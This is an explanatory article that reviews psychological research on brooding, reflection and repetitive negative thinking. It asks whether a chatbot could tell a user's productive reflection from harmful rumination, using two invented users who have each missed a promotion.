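# Can conversational AI tell productive reflection from harmful rumination in users?

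## Rumination, reflection and why the difference matters to a chatbot

In psychology, rumination is dwelling repeatedly and passively on one's own distress and its causes and consequences. Reflection is deliberately examining one's thoughts and feelings to understand or solve a problem. Both can involve going over the same painful matter many times, and people may not know which one they are doing. The distinction matters in practice now that people take their worries to chatbots built on language models. A chatbot is available at any hour and will keep responding on the same subject, so little outside the user limits how often the same worry comes up.

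### The terms

Repetitive negative thinking is the broadest of these terms. Funk, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *An ecological momentary assessment study assessing repetitive negative thinking*, describe it as a style of thinking that centres on negative content and feels intrusive and hard to disengage from. It includes both rumination and worry, according to Yang (2026) in *Repetitive negative thinking as a transdiagnostic bridge between childhood trauma and depression*. The process of thinking seems to matter more than its content for predicting mental disorder, according to several studies cited in a meta-analysis of treatments, *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking*.

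Worry is about the future, whereas rumination is usually about past losses and failures. Watkins (2008), in *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought*, uses a 1983 definition of worry as an attempt at mental problem-solving about something uncertain that may turn out badly ("What if they have an accident?"). In practice, worry and rumination can overlap, since someone who has missed a promotion can go over the interview and dread next year's round in the same evening. Worry is also not always harmful. Watkins notes a proposal that it serves as an alarm and prompts preparation as long as it stays objective, controllable and brief.

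*Rumination Reconsidered* (Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema, 2003) gave brooding and reflection their present meanings by sorting ten statements from the standard rumination questionnaire into two groups. Brooding is passively comparing one's situation with a standard one has not met. A typical statement is "Why can't I handle things better?", and another is about wishing a recent event had gone better. The reflection statements describe things a person does, such as writing down thoughts and analysing them. The main reason for distinguishing the two is that, over a year, brooding was associated with more depression and reflection with slightly less.

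Two features of this scheme cause confusion. One is that reflection sits inside a questionnaire about rumination, so older studies that report a single rumination score have mixed the two. The other is that several of the reflection statements have the person trying to work out why they are depressed. Asking "why" is therefore no proof of brooding. (Some psychologists also use "reflection" for a pleasurable curiosity about oneself, which Watkins covers in his review. That is a different thing from what a distressed person does when trying to get to the bottom of a bad week.)

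These terms can all describe either a trait or a state. *The Potential of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Cognitive Rumination* (Arnold and Young, 2025) distinguishes trait rumination, a lasting tendency to ruminate, from state rumination, a current episode that often follows an upsetting event. Researchers usually measure the trait with a questionnaire about what people generally do when they feel low. To measure the state, they send short questions to people's phones several times a day, a method known as ecological momentary assessment.

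The two kinds of measure agree less than one might expect. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* (Webb, Hilt and colleagues, 2025) compared them in 412 people from four trials of meditation apps. Scores on the questionnaires and phone prompts correlated at between 0.28 and 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Changes in people's scores on one measure during the trial were not significantly related to changes on the other. Both measures still helped predict whether depression improved, so neither can be dismissed. A conversation gives a chatbot, at best, a glimpse of a user's state, so one bad evening is not enough to conclude that the user is prone to rumination in general.

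### The claim that dwelling prolongs distress

The idea that rumination does harm goes back to the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and her response styles theory. In *Responses to depression and their effects on the duration of depressive episodes* (1991), she proposed that people who focus on their symptoms, and on the possible causes and consequences of those symptoms, stay depressed longer than people who act to distract themselves. She gave two reasons. Dwelling on a low mood gives it time to affect thinking, so that memories and prospects look worse than they otherwise would. It also interferes with ordinary action and problem-solving, so the circumstances that caused the mood stay as they were.

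Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) describe the healthy alternative to rumination as first lifting the mood with something pleasant or neutral, then turning to the problem, so the theory does not advise people to avoid their problems. They use "rumination" for thoughts like "What's wrong with me that I feel this way?" that lead to nothing constructive.

Early support came from a diary study, *Response styles and the duration of episodes of depressed mood* (Nolen-Hoeksema, Morrow and Fredrickson, 1993), in which 79 people recorded their moods and how they responded to them for 30 consecutive days. The more ruminative responses people reported, the longer their low moods lasted, even after the researchers accounted for how bad the mood was at the start. Most participants (83%) responded to low moods in a consistent way. The evidence is suggestive, but the study was observational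 and can't rule out that people with harder problems both think about them more and stay low for longer.

Nolen-Hoeksema later revised the claim. Her theory was meant to explain how long depression lasts, but in *Rethinking Rumination* (2008), she and two colleagues concluded that rumination predicts the onset of depression more consistently than its duration. Rumination did help to predict duration in people who also had a negative cognitive style. Dozens of experiments showed that pleasant distractions relieve a depressed mood, but people who reported using them more were not consistently less depressed. The three researchers still considered other parts of the theory well supported, including the claims that rumination worsens depression, impairs problem-solving and reduces social support.

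Other psychologists had doubted from the start that repeated thought is inherently bad. On one rival account, which Watkins also reviews, people keep returning to a matter because it concerns a goal they have not reached, and the thinking is useful only if it brings the goal closer. Treynor and colleagues suggested that the two camps had partly been measuring different things. This seems right to us, though it leaves open what makes a train of thought useful and whether the thinker can tell. Lyubomirsky and Tkach (2004) observe that many people believe focusing inward when they are low will bring insight, so a person who is brooding may sincerely describe it as working things through.

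### Two people passed over for promotion

Two invented users, Colin and Ruth, show how the difference would appear to a chatbot. Each has lost a promotion to a colleague and writes to a chatbot on three evenings of the same week.

On Monday Colin writes, "They gave the job to someone else. I feel awful and I can't sleep. Why does this always happen to me?" On Wednesday he writes, "Still miserable. Eight years there, and people who started after me are all above me now. What is wrong with me?" On Friday he writes, "It still hurts. I keep wishing the interview had gone better. I should be a manager by now. Why can't I handle things?"

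On Monday, Ruth writes, "They gave the job to someone else. I feel awful and I can't sleep. I want to understand what went wrong." On Wednesday she writes, "Still miserable. Going back over it, I think I lost them on the budget question, because I had no figures ready." On Friday she writes, "It still hurts. Two of their questions were about managing people, and I've never done it. I'll ask for a team to lead."

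Colin and Ruth have each written 65 words, name their sadness in the same phrases, express similar amounts of distress and keep returning to the subject. They differ in what they do with it. Colin measures himself against colleagues and against the manager he should already be, and his question on Friday is much the same as his question on Monday. Ruth has a guess about the cause by Wednesday and a plan by Friday. *Differences Between Subclinical Ruminators and Reflectors in Narrating Autobiographical Memories*, a 2021 study, draws a similar contrast, describing rumination as circular and inconclusive, and reflection as linear and leading to a conclusion. It also notes that rumination, though mainly a quality of thinking, can affect how a person talks to others.

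Colin and Ruth are simplified examples. Most people in their position would write some of Colin's sentences and some of Ruth's, perhaps in the same message. Even these two are hard to tell apart on Monday, because their messages differ only in the last sentence. Colin could go on from his "why" to a productive inquiry, while Ruth's wish to understand could lead to a month of fruitless analysis.

### How many people bring such worries to a chatbot

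Surveys from the second half of 2026 differ widely on how many people use AI for emotional support, mostly because they asked different people different questions. In November, Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on research by Dorit Hadar Shoval into adults who already use generative AI. The preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, reports that 29.3% of 584 users had turned to these tools for emotional support or advice on coping, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. According to Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science magazine *Hayadan*, the respondents were in Israel and the measure counted anyone who had used AI this way at least once.

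A US survey by the Washington Post and Elon University found that 27% of respondents ask chatbots personal, emotional or social questions, a category much broader than distress. Kim Da-un (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24, describes that survey alongside a Korean poll of 1,110 young job seekers, 70% of whom said they had confided a worry to generative AI.

In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary students in England, only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2025) reported a far higher share using them for mental health advice. The American sample included young adults and answered a different question, so the two figures don't show that use fell.

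| Who answered | What they had used a chatbot for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students in England | Mental health support | 2.7% |
| US adolescents and young adults | Mental health advice | about 12.5% |
| US adults | Personal, emotional or social questions | 27% |
| Adult AI users in Israel | Emotional support or coping advice, at least once | 29.3% |
| The severely distressed among those Israeli users | The same | 47.0% |
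| Young job seekers in Korea | Confiding a worry | 70% |

A safe reading is that the practice is common among adults who use AI at all, and more common among those who are distressed. A survey of this kind cannot show what causes the link with distress. In Hadar Shoval's data, distress was the main predictor of use, and the preprint's interpretation is that need drives people to the chatbot. That is plausible, but the same numbers would also appear if long talks with a chatbot kept people distressed, or if something else, such as living alone, led to both.

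Relief is no better evidence of benefit. Half of the Americans who used chatbots in this way said the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or upset, but someone can feel better after a conversation and still have the same one again the next night. All of these figures count people who sought support, so they do not show how many came back repeatedly with one worry, or how many of those were brooding.

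### Three questions, and what an assistant can see

For Colin and Ruth, the practical problem comes down to three questions, and the order matters.

1. Can anyone, or any program, detect the difference from the conversation?
2. Does the assistant's engagement make brooding worse?
3. What should the assistant do?

Detection comes first because mistakes in either direction can do harm. An assistant that mistakes Ruth's reflection for rumination interrupts productive thinking and may well insult her, while one that treats Colin's rumination as reflection encourages him to continue it. If detection turns out to be unreliable, the assistant needs a way of replying that works reasonably well for both of them.

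The stakes depend on how the assistant's replies affect Colin. He might have spent the evening brooding anyway, in which case the chat only makes the brooding visible. But if sympathetic replies lengthen the episode, the assistant is part of the cause. It needs some idea of whether Colin is ruminating and how its replies affect him before it can sensibly choose between listening, offering another interpretation, suggesting a next step and leaving the matter alone. That choice also involves Colin's right to think about his own life as he likes.

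All three depend on what information the assistant receives. It has the words of the messages and their order. The service can also record when messages arrive, so an assistant with access to those times could notice that a message came at three in the morning, or that it was the fourth on the same subject within an hour. Earlier sessions are available only if the assistant has memory, meaning that the service stores past conversations or notes on them and supplies these to the model later. Without memory, the assistant would see Colin's Friday message as one sad message from a stranger, and couldn't compare it with Monday's to see that his question has hardly changed.

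Even a full record has gaps that a researcher would try to avoid. In the trials that Webb and colleagues analysed, the apps prompted people three or four times a day whether or not anything was wrong. Chatbot users choose when to write, and many will write when they feel worst, so the record may make them look more stuck than they are. Silence is also hard to interpret. If Colin writes nothing the following week, he may have recovered or taken the worry to his sister. Dolan reported that nearly all the English students who used chatbots for support were also getting help elsewhere, so their chats would have covered only part of what they were doing about their troubles.

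Funk and colleagues measure repetitive negative thinking in daily life by how repetitive, intrusive, uncontrollable and distressing the thoughts are. Repetition can show in a transcript, but the other three features are experiences that the assistant learns of only if the user mentions them. Sensors would not easily provide this missing information. Arnold and Young found only nine studies that used wearable devices to detect rumination, most often from the skin's electrical conductance, and they caution that many such bodily signals also occur in other conditions.

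An assistant's largest blind spot is the user's life between messages. Ruth may never ask for a team. She may lie awake until four rehearsing the budget question and send the chatbot only her sensible thoughts. Colin may have gone to his manager on Thursday and got a useful answer, then left it out of his message on Friday night because he was sad. The assistant can ask about these things, and asking Colin what has happened since Wednesday would probably help more than studying his wording closely. But it would still have only his account, given in whatever mood he was in when he wrote.

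## What brooding and reflection predict

Psychologists have mostly studied the effects of brooding and reflection by giving people questionnaires and checking months later who has become more depressed. The results give some reason to worry about Colin, although brooding predicts only slightly more depression over time. They give less reason to feel reassured about Ruth, because the common view that reflection is harmless, or even protective, depends heavily on a statistical adjustment that is easy to misread.

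### Splitting the questionnaire

The standard measure of rumination is the Ruminative Responses Scale, which Nolen-Hoeksema revised several times. In *Susan Nolen-Hoeksema's Rumination Scale*, her co-author Gonzalez recommends the 22-statement version. Each statement describes something a person might think or do when sad, and people rate how often they do it, from 1 (almost never) to 4 (almost always).

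By about 2000, several research groups had noticed that some statements on the scale, such as "think about how sad you feel", closely resembled statements on depression questionnaires, such as "I feel sad". A depressed person will tend to agree with both, so the two scores would rise together even if rumination did no harm. Treynor and colleagues therefore removed 12 statements, including ones about fatigue, loneliness and poor concentration.

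They then used principal components analysis to find which of the remaining ten statements people tended to answer alike. The statements fell into two groups of five. The brooding group includes "What am I doing to deserve this?" and "Why do I have problems other people don't have?" The reflection group includes a statement about going off alone to think about one's feelings.

The split between brooding and reflection is less clear than its later popularity suggests. The two groups of statements accounted for only about half of the variation in people's answers. Wording may also explain part of the split, because the brooding statements all begin with "think" and sound gloomy, while the reflection statements are neutral in tone and mostly describe actions. When the researchers put the 12 discarded statements back and again looked for two groups, reflection still formed its own group, but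 brooding merged with the statements about depression. Without those 12, brooding did separate from the items of a standard depression questionnaire. Brooding seems harder than reflection to distinguish from depression, which matters when judging how well it predicts depression.

### Results over a year

The data came from interviews with randomly selected adults in Oakland, San Francisco and San Jose. The first round had 1,328 participants, and the analysis used the 1,130 who also gave complete answers a year later.

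A correlation expresses how closely two measures move together, from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing one score doesn't help predict the other. Its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common. At the first interview, brooding correlated with depression at 0.44 (about 19% of the variation) and reflection at 0.12 (about 1%). The same scores correlated with depression a year later at 0.37 for brooding and 0.08 for reflection. The five brooding statements correlated with depression nearly as strongly as the full set of 22, which gave 0.48 at the first interview and 0.38 a year later.

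These figures don't show that brooding came first, because people who are depressed one year are likely to be depressed the next. Treynor and colleagues also fitted a regression model to deal with this. A regression coefficient is the difference in an outcome associated with a one-unit difference in one predictor when the other predictors stay the same. Researchers often standardise it by expressing both differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread.

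The standardised coefficient for brooding was 0.16. Among people who started out equally depressed and equally reflective, those one standard deviation higher in brooding were 0.16 standard deviations more depressed a year later, or roughly two-thirds of a point on a questionnaire where the average score was about 4. The coefficient for reflection was −0.06, so higher reflection predicted very slightly less depression. Depression at the first interview predicted later depression far better than either style of thinking, with a coefficient of 0.51.

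Depression at the start also predicted more brooding (0.11) and more reflection (0.18) later. A sense of control over one's life distinguished the two more clearly, since people who felt little control brooded more (a correlation of −0.26) but reflected about as much as everyone else.

### Reflection out of curiosity

The other meaning of reflection, curiosity about oneself, has its own questionnaire. Psychologists had found that people who pay a lot of attention to themselves tend to know themselves better but also to be more distressed. In his 1995 doctoral thesis, *Self-consciousness and the five factor model of personality*, Trapnell argued that the usual measure of self-attention had mixed two motives. Some people examine themselves because of a threat, loss or injustice, which he called rumination, and others do so out of curiosity, which he called reflection. Rumination correlated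 with neuroticism, a tendency towards unpleasant emotions, and reflection with openness to experience.

Trapnell and Jennifer Campbell published the resulting Rumination-Reflection Questionnaire in *Private self-consciousness and the five-factor model of personality* (1999). It has 12 statements for each trait. *Daydream Believer*, a study of mind-wandering, quotes "I love exploring my 'inner' self" as an example of reflection. One of the rumination statements is about dwelling on events for a long time afterwards.

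Someone who has not felt sad in months could still score high on this kind of reflection. Ruth analyses her interview because losing the job hurt, so we can learn little about her from evidence that curious people understand themselves well.

Reflecting on oneself out of curiosity does not reliably protect against depression either. *Self-rumination, self-reflection, and depression* (2009) examined why earlier research had not always linked such reflection to less depression, and concluded that rumination cancels out its benefit. People who do a lot of both would then gain little from the reflection.

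### Later evidence on depression

Follow-up studies since 2003 have given mixed results. *Transdiagnostic factors in symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress*, a systematic review, covers thirteen studies of rumination and depression. In one, rumination predicted depressive symptoms four years later, and vice versa. In another, neither brooding nor reflection predicted depression after a year, once the researchers controlled for initial depression and mindfulness (attending to the present without judging it).

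*Cognitive Control and Ruminative Responses to Stress* tracked people's thinking and mood in the hours after an exam. Each extra point of brooding was associated with 0.19 points more negative mood at the next measurement. For reflection the figure was 0.07, which could easily have arisen by chance. This is fair evidence that brooding precedes slightly worse mood. But the difference between the two figures is about as large as the uncertainty in it, so the study is poor evidence that reflection is any different.

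There is less evidence about recovery. *Attentional Disengagement Deficits Predict Brooding, but Not Reflection, Over a One-Year Period* (Allard and Yaroslavsky, 2019) notes that ruminative habits outlast depressive episodes and predict new ones. *Decoding ruminative reflection in healthy individuals* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which reflection predicted a later fall in depression, and suggests that reflection may help people recover, which is an optimistic reading given how few studies there are.

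### Is reflection harmless?

People who reflect more tend to be more depressed at the time. This was true in all three samples below, and the link was much stronger in two of them than in the Californian interviews.

| Sample | Brooding with depression | Reflection with depression | Brooding with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130 Californian adults (Treynor and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
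| 129 people, 46% with a history of depression (Allard and Yaroslavsky) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 84 adults with no history of mental disorder (Wei and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

(The figures in the last row take account of age and sex, and the final one of depression too.)

Allard and Yaroslavsky concluded that the reflection statements lacked clinical validity in their sample, because reflection scores rose with signs of illness and were hard to distinguish from brooding scores. They also report that studies disagree, with some finding no link between reflection and depression, some finding reflection as bad as brooding, and some finding benefits.

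Much of the case for reflection comes from analyses that hold brooding constant. The published correlations are enough to show what this does. Write r for a correlation, with R for reflection, B for brooding and D for depression. The standardised coefficient for reflection, holding brooding constant, is then:

(r_RD − r_BD × r_BR) / (1 − r_BR²)

For the first Californian interview, this is (0.12 − 0.44 × 0.37) / (1 − 0.37²), or about −0.05, so a small positive link becomes a small negative one. The same calculation for depression a year later turns 0.08 into −0.07. With Allard and Yaroslavsky's figures, the link shrinks from 0.38 to 0.03, so reflection looks neutral.

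This casts doubt on Treynor and colleagues' suggestion that reflection might go with distress in the short term and relieve it later, perhaps by helping people solve their problems. They were comparing an unadjusted figure from the first interview with an adjusted one from a year later. At both interviews, the link between reflection and distress is slightly positive before the adjustment and slightly negative after it. They did warn that reflection might be acting as a suppressor variable, one whose role in a model depends on the other predictors included.

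The adjusted figure compares people who brood equally but reflect to different degrees. If trying to understand a problem sometimes turns into brooding, as Nolen-Hoeksema believed, then reflection would do some of its damage through brooding, and holding brooding constant would hide that damage.

Adjusting for brooding can also make reflection look beneficial when it has no effect. If low mood and frequent reflection both lead people to brood, two people can have the same brooding score for different reasons. One reflects constantly, which may be enough to explain her brooding. The other rarely reflects, so his brooding is more likely to come from low mood. She will tend to look healthier than he does, even if reflection has never helped her.

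The unadjusted figure also has a problem, because low mood may prompt people to reflect. It is still the more useful of the two for guessing how a stranger is doing, because someone who reflects a lot when sad is, if anything, somewhat more likely to be depressed. Neither figure shows what would happen if a chatbot encouraged Ruth to keep analysing. Finding that out would take experiments that induce different kinds of thinking. Some researchers nonetheless treat the matter as partly settled. *Increased insular functional connectivity during repetitive negative thinking in major depression* left the reflection statements out of its measure of negative thinking, partly because they might indicate protection against depression.

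### Depressed patients and other groups

The distinction between brooding and reflection may be least reliable for the people who most need help. In *Brooding and Reflection Reconsidered*, Whitmer and Gotlib (2011) tested the two groups of statements separately in people who were currently, formerly and never depressed. Wei and colleagues summarize research on this question as showing that brooding and reflection are distinct in healthy people but become intertwined in patients. In their own healthy volunteers, however, the two scores correlated at 0.62 even with depression held constant, so the overlap may not be limited to patients.

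*Brooding and neuroticism are strongly interrelated manifestations of the phenome of depression* (Vasupanrajit, Maes and colleagues, 2023) compared 74 depressed Thai students with 44 healthy ones. The depressed students scored higher on both brooding and reflection, and those who brooded most also reflected most. The researchers could not statistically separate brooding from neuroticism or depression, and argue that all three express the same condition. Their brooding measure included 11 of the statements that Treynor and colleagues had discarded for resembling depression, so the measure itself produced some of this overlap.

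In another group of patients with major depression, *Rumination mediates the relationship between overgeneral autobiographical memory and depression* entered brooding and reflection into one model. Each extra point of brooding was associated with 0.43 points more depression, and each extra point of reflection with 0.23 points more. The reflection result was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction of more depression even with brooding in the model, so it gives no sign that reflection protected these patients.

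*Memory Specificity and Mindfulness Jointly Moderate the Effect of Reflective Pondering* studied people with repeated episodes of depression. The link between reflection and symptoms depended on how mindful they were and how specifically they remembered events, while brooding did not improve the prediction of symptoms. The word "reflection" may therefore cover both better and worse ways of thinking about a problem.

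Results also vary by age and sex in ways that are hard to interpret. Sütterlin, Paap and colleagues (2012), in *Rumination and Age*, found the same two groups of statements among 299 people aged 15 to 87. Reflection was more closely tied to depression in the youngest and oldest men than in men aged 25 to 37, but women showed no such pattern. Splitting 299 people by age and sex leaves small groups, so the difference could well be due to chance. The scale was also poor at distinguishing moderately high scorers from very high ones, which limits its use for identifying the heaviest brooders.

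*Cross‐Cultural Influences on the Association Between Rumination and Psychopathology*, a systematic review, describes a study of 709 university students. Brooding and reflection were both associated with depression among ethnic minority students, but only brooding was among White students. There were about half as many White students as ethnic minority students, so a weak link would have been harder to detect among them.

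### Suicidal thoughts and attempts

The same problems are more serious when the outcome is suicide. *Rumination, Suicidal Ideation, and Suicide Attempts*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies by Rogers and Joiner, reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For suicidal thoughts, g was 0.63 for brooding (plausible range 0.35 to 0.90) and 0.38 for reflection (0.10 to 0.65). Both results were statistically significant, so reflection was also associated with suicidal thoughts and did not indicate safety.

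For suicide attempts, Rogers and Joiner had only four studies each of brooding and reflection. The estimated link was 0.47 for brooding (range 0.02 to 0.91) and 0.09 for reflection (range −0.54 to 0.72). The researchers detected no link between reflection and attempts, but the range is wide enough to include both a useful protective effect and a link stronger than the one estimated for brooding. All the studies of attempts measured thinking style and attempts at the same time, so they could not show whether the thinking came before the attempt.

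*Global and reflective rumination are related to suicide attempts*, a study of hospital patients with major depressive episodes, found the reverse pattern. Patients who had attempted suicide scored higher on both styles, but after adjustment for the severity of depression and anxiety, only reflection was still linked to attempts. One likely reason is that brooding overlaps more with severity, so the adjustment removes more of it. Here again, which style looks dangerous depends partly on what researchers hold constant.

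Evidence on self-harm and similar behaviour is no clearer. Borg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the role of brooding, distress, and negative urgency in dysregulated behaviors*, surveyed 385 young people seeking treatment. Brooding had no separate link with a combined measure of self-injury, substance use and disordered eating once the analysis included distress and the tendency to act rashly when upset. They also cite earlier research that linked a history of self-injury to reflection but not to brooding. These findings all come from questionnaires, but they give an assistant no reason to be less concerned about suicide risk when a distressed user sounds thoughtful and analytical.

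### Sampling thoughts in daily life

When people answer a questionnaire about their habits, they may partly report what they believe about their own thinking, which is one reason to ask about the present moment instead. In *Ruminative self-focus and negative affect*, Moberly and Watkins asked 93 adults about their current thoughts and feelings eight times a day for a week, and found that people felt worse at moments when they were ruminating.

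Funk and colleagues applied the method to 1,176 people aged 16 to 22 in Belgium, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, all taking part in trials of self-help apps. The trials excluded anyone who had ever had major depression. The app was meant to prompt participants five times a day for ten days. Participants rated four statements from 1 to 7, such as "I get stuck on certain negative thoughts and can't move on". The statements describe the process of thinking without specifying what the thoughts are about.

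For comparison, participants filled in the brooding statements and a worry questionnaire at the start. Both concern particular content, one's own low mood for brooding and future troubles for worry. The table gives standardised coefficients for depression with all three measures in the model. The follow-up figures also control for initial depression.

| Measure | Start | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
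|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative thinking in daily life | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Brooding questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Worry questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The daily ratings were the best of the three measures at predicting later depression, and the only measure with a statistically significant result at twelve months. They also predicted anxiety and lower well-being at every follow-up. The questionnaires did better at the start, and the worry questionnaire still helped predict anxiety one and three months later.

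This result does not show that process predicts symptoms better than content. Process was measured daily, while both content measures were one-off questionnaires, so either difference could explain the result. Funk and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a further study that included a process-based questionnaire and gave similar results, but that mainly suggests that daily sampling adds something. A fair test would need daily ratings of content as well.

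Timing may also have given the daily ratings an advantage over the initial questionnaires. Participants gave the ratings afterwards, so they could reflect later changes in mood. A fire at the server centre disrupted the prompts, and the researchers then accepted ratings from as late as day 60, after the one-month follow-up had ended. For average scores, the results were similar when the analysis included only the 796 people with ratings from the planned period. One of the four statements participants rated is about feeling weighed down by negative thoughts, which brings back the overlap with depression that Treynor and colleagues had tried to remove.

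The study supports asking people about their thinking as it happens, although participants answered only 26% of prompts on average. It did not measure reflection, so it doesn't show whether purposeful thinking is any safer. Funk and colleagues also tested whether the carry-over of negative thinking from one prompt to the next predicted depression. This carry-over is close to the everyday idea of being stuck. More of it predicted more depression after one month but not after three or twelve, and because of missing answers they could calculate it for only 665 people.

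## What makes repeated thinking helpful or harmful

Questionnaires can't show what a way of thinking does to someone, so psychologists have also told people how to think for a few minutes and measured the effects. Their experiments point to several features that might separate useful thinking from brooding: how abstract it is, whether the person sees events through their own eyes or as an observer, whether they can stop, and whether the thinking makes progress. Each feature helps distinguish the two in some cases but misleads in others. People's own sense of gaining insight is a poor test of whether their thinking is useful.

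### Eight minutes of rumination

Sonja Lyubomirsky and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema ran many of the early experiments. They compared students who already felt low, a state psychologists call dysphoria, with students who did not. Some students in each group spent eight minutes concentrating on sentences about themselves and their feelings, such as "Think about the kind of person you are". The others concentrated on sentences about other things, such as the size of the Statue of Liberty, for the same length of time.

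*The Consequences of Dysphoric Rumination* (Lyubomirsky and Tkach, 2003) reports that the self-focused sentences kept dysphoric students low or made them feel worse, while the distracting ones made them feel better. Students who did not start out low did not become low. In one study, students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder. Dysphoric students who ruminated talked about falling grades, money and family quarrels, and blamed themselves ("I'm lazy"). Students who were not dysphoric were given the same instructions, but they had more optimistic thoughts and dwelt less on problems.

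In a 1995 experiment, dysphoric and non-dysphoric students spent eight minutes either ruminating or distracting themselves. They then imagined difficulties, such as a friend who seems to be avoiding them, and wrote down the steps they would take. Dysphoric students who had ruminated produced less effective solutions than the other three groups. Low mood alone doesn't explain this, because dysphoric students who had distracted themselves did not show the deficit.

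These experiments are good evidence that turning inward can do harm, but Watkins points out that most compared rumination only with distraction, so part of the difference may come from distraction helping. Adding a group with nothing to do would not solve this problem, because dysphoric people left alone may ruminate anyway. Experiments on worry did include a group with no instructions, and worry still lowered mood.

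It is less clear why the sentences harm only people who are already low. Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009) suggest two explanations. Dysphoric people may have more negative associations with themselves, so any prompt about the self brings up something unpleasant, or the cause may be their sadness at that moment. Ciesla and Roberts (2007) found support for a version of the first. They put people in a sad mood and then had them either ruminate or distract themselves for eight minutes. Rumination went with a lower mood mainly in people who held harsh beliefs about themselves.

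A tendency to ruminate matters less here than what someone is doing at the time. In *Is Trait Rumination Associated with the Ability to Generate Effective Problem Solving*, Hasegawa, Nishimura and colleagues (2015) gave 223 Japanese students a similar written test and found no link between their rumination scores and the quality of their solutions. Earlier studies of depressed people had found a strong link, with correlations of about −0.5. The researchers attribute the difference to depressed ruminators starting to ruminate during the test, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

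Timing may also matter. UMaine's *Distraction From Negative Feelings Linked to Improved Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which people watched an upsetting film clip, then ruminated or distracted themselves in different sequences. Those who distracted themselves first solved problems better afterwards, whether they then ruminated or kept distracting themselves.

None of this distinguishes Colin from Ruth. Both feel low on Monday, and turning inward tends to go badly in that state. Ruth might benefit more from trying to understand the interview the next day than that same night.

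### Abstract and concrete thinking

Watkins proposed that the effect of dwelling on something bad depends largely on processing mode, which is whether the person thinks about it abstractly or concretely. Abstract thinking is about causes, meanings and implications, without the particular circumstances. Concrete thinking is about what happened, how it happened and what to do next. *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking* gives "why is this always happening to me?" as an example of abstract thinking and "what can I do next?" as an example of concrete thinking. The first is almost exactly what Colin writes on Monday.

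Watkins and Moulds tested the idea in 2005 with depressed patients. As in the earlier experiments, all of them dwelt on their feelings and symptoms. One group thought about the causes, meanings and consequences of those feelings, while the other focused on the experience of having them. The second group then did better at solving social problems. Both groups thought about the same unpleasant subject, so its unpleasantness cannot explain the difference.

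In another experiment, people who had recovered from depression normally solved problems as well as people who had never been depressed, but they did worse when researchers kept asking them "Why did this problem happen?" Currently depressed people usually do badly on such tasks. Asking them "How are you deciding what to do next?" reduced their deficit without improving their mood.

The effect can outlast the session. In a third experiment, people failed at a task and then wrote about it. Some answered questions such as "Why did you feel this way?" and others answered questions such as "How did you feel moment-by-moment?". Twelve hours later, being prone to preoccupation was linked to a worse mood among those who had written about "why", but not among those who had written about "how".

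According to Watkins, part of the explanation for these results is that abstract thinking contains few details that could suggest an action and makes it easy to go from one failure to "I am worthless". The same habit of generalising can be useful after a success.

Watkins and Roberts (2020), in *Reflecting on rumination*, report that several other research groups have since found similar effects. For example, abstract thinking led to more regret after people wrote about a past decision and more unwanted memories after they watched videos of accidents. These independent results are important because Watkins devised the theory and earns royalties from a manual for a therapy based on it.

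One of the theory's two unresolved problems is that "concrete" covers two rather different activities, as Cova, Garcia and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences*. A person can attend to a feeling moment by moment or work out what to do, and the experiments have used both.

Concrete thinking is not the same as reflection. *Assessing Repetitive Negative Thinking Using Categorical and Transdiagnostic Approaches* cites a questionnaire study in which abstract thinking correlated with brooding (0.62) but not significantly with reflection (0.14). Concrete thinking correlated with neither (0.01 and 0.10). In that study, people who brooded more tended to think more abstractly, but people who scored higher on reflection did not tend to think more concretely.

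This feature separates the two users well by Wednesday, when Colin asks what is wrong with him and Ruth has found the budget question. It is less helpful on Monday, because Ruth's "I want to understand what went wrong" is also a search for causes.

### Seeing oneself from outside

Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk take a more favourable view of asking "why". They argue that people need explanations for what happens to them, and that searching for an explanation does harm when people relive the event through their own eyes, which they call self-immersion. The alternative is self-distancing, which means viewing the experience as an observer would. Someone might picture themselves from across the room, refer to themselves by name, or imagine looking back on the event years later.

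According to a summary by Cova and colleagues, people who analysed a bad experience from a distance felt less upset, both at the time and later, than people who analysed it while immersed in it. They also ruminated less and had lower blood pressure. The pattern also appeared in people with symptoms of depression and in patients with a diagnosis.

These results are consistent, but Kross or Ayduk co-wrote every study that Cova and colleagues cite for them. Kross also co-wrote a study in which distancing protected anxious caregivers of children with cancer from distress. Another group's study of veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had a weaker result, since distancing reduced the veterans' physical reactions to trauma memories but not the distress they reported.

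The two theories appear to give opposite advice about asking "why". Watkins treats it as the mark of harmful thinking about bad experiences, while Kross and Ayduk recommend it, if done from a psychological distance. Cova and colleagues found only one study that compared the two approaches directly. The study separated judgemental from non-judgemental abstract thinking, and the non-judgemental kind had the best results, better even than concrete thinking.

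Watkins describes further evidence for this. When researchers reworded the reflection statements from the rumination questionnaire to play down self-criticism, people's scores no longer correlated with depression. This is only one experiment and one correlation, but it suggests that self-judgement may be a better warning sign than the word "why". Colin ("What is wrong with me?") and Ruth ("what went wrong") are both looking for a cause, but only Colin assumes that the cause is a defect in himself.

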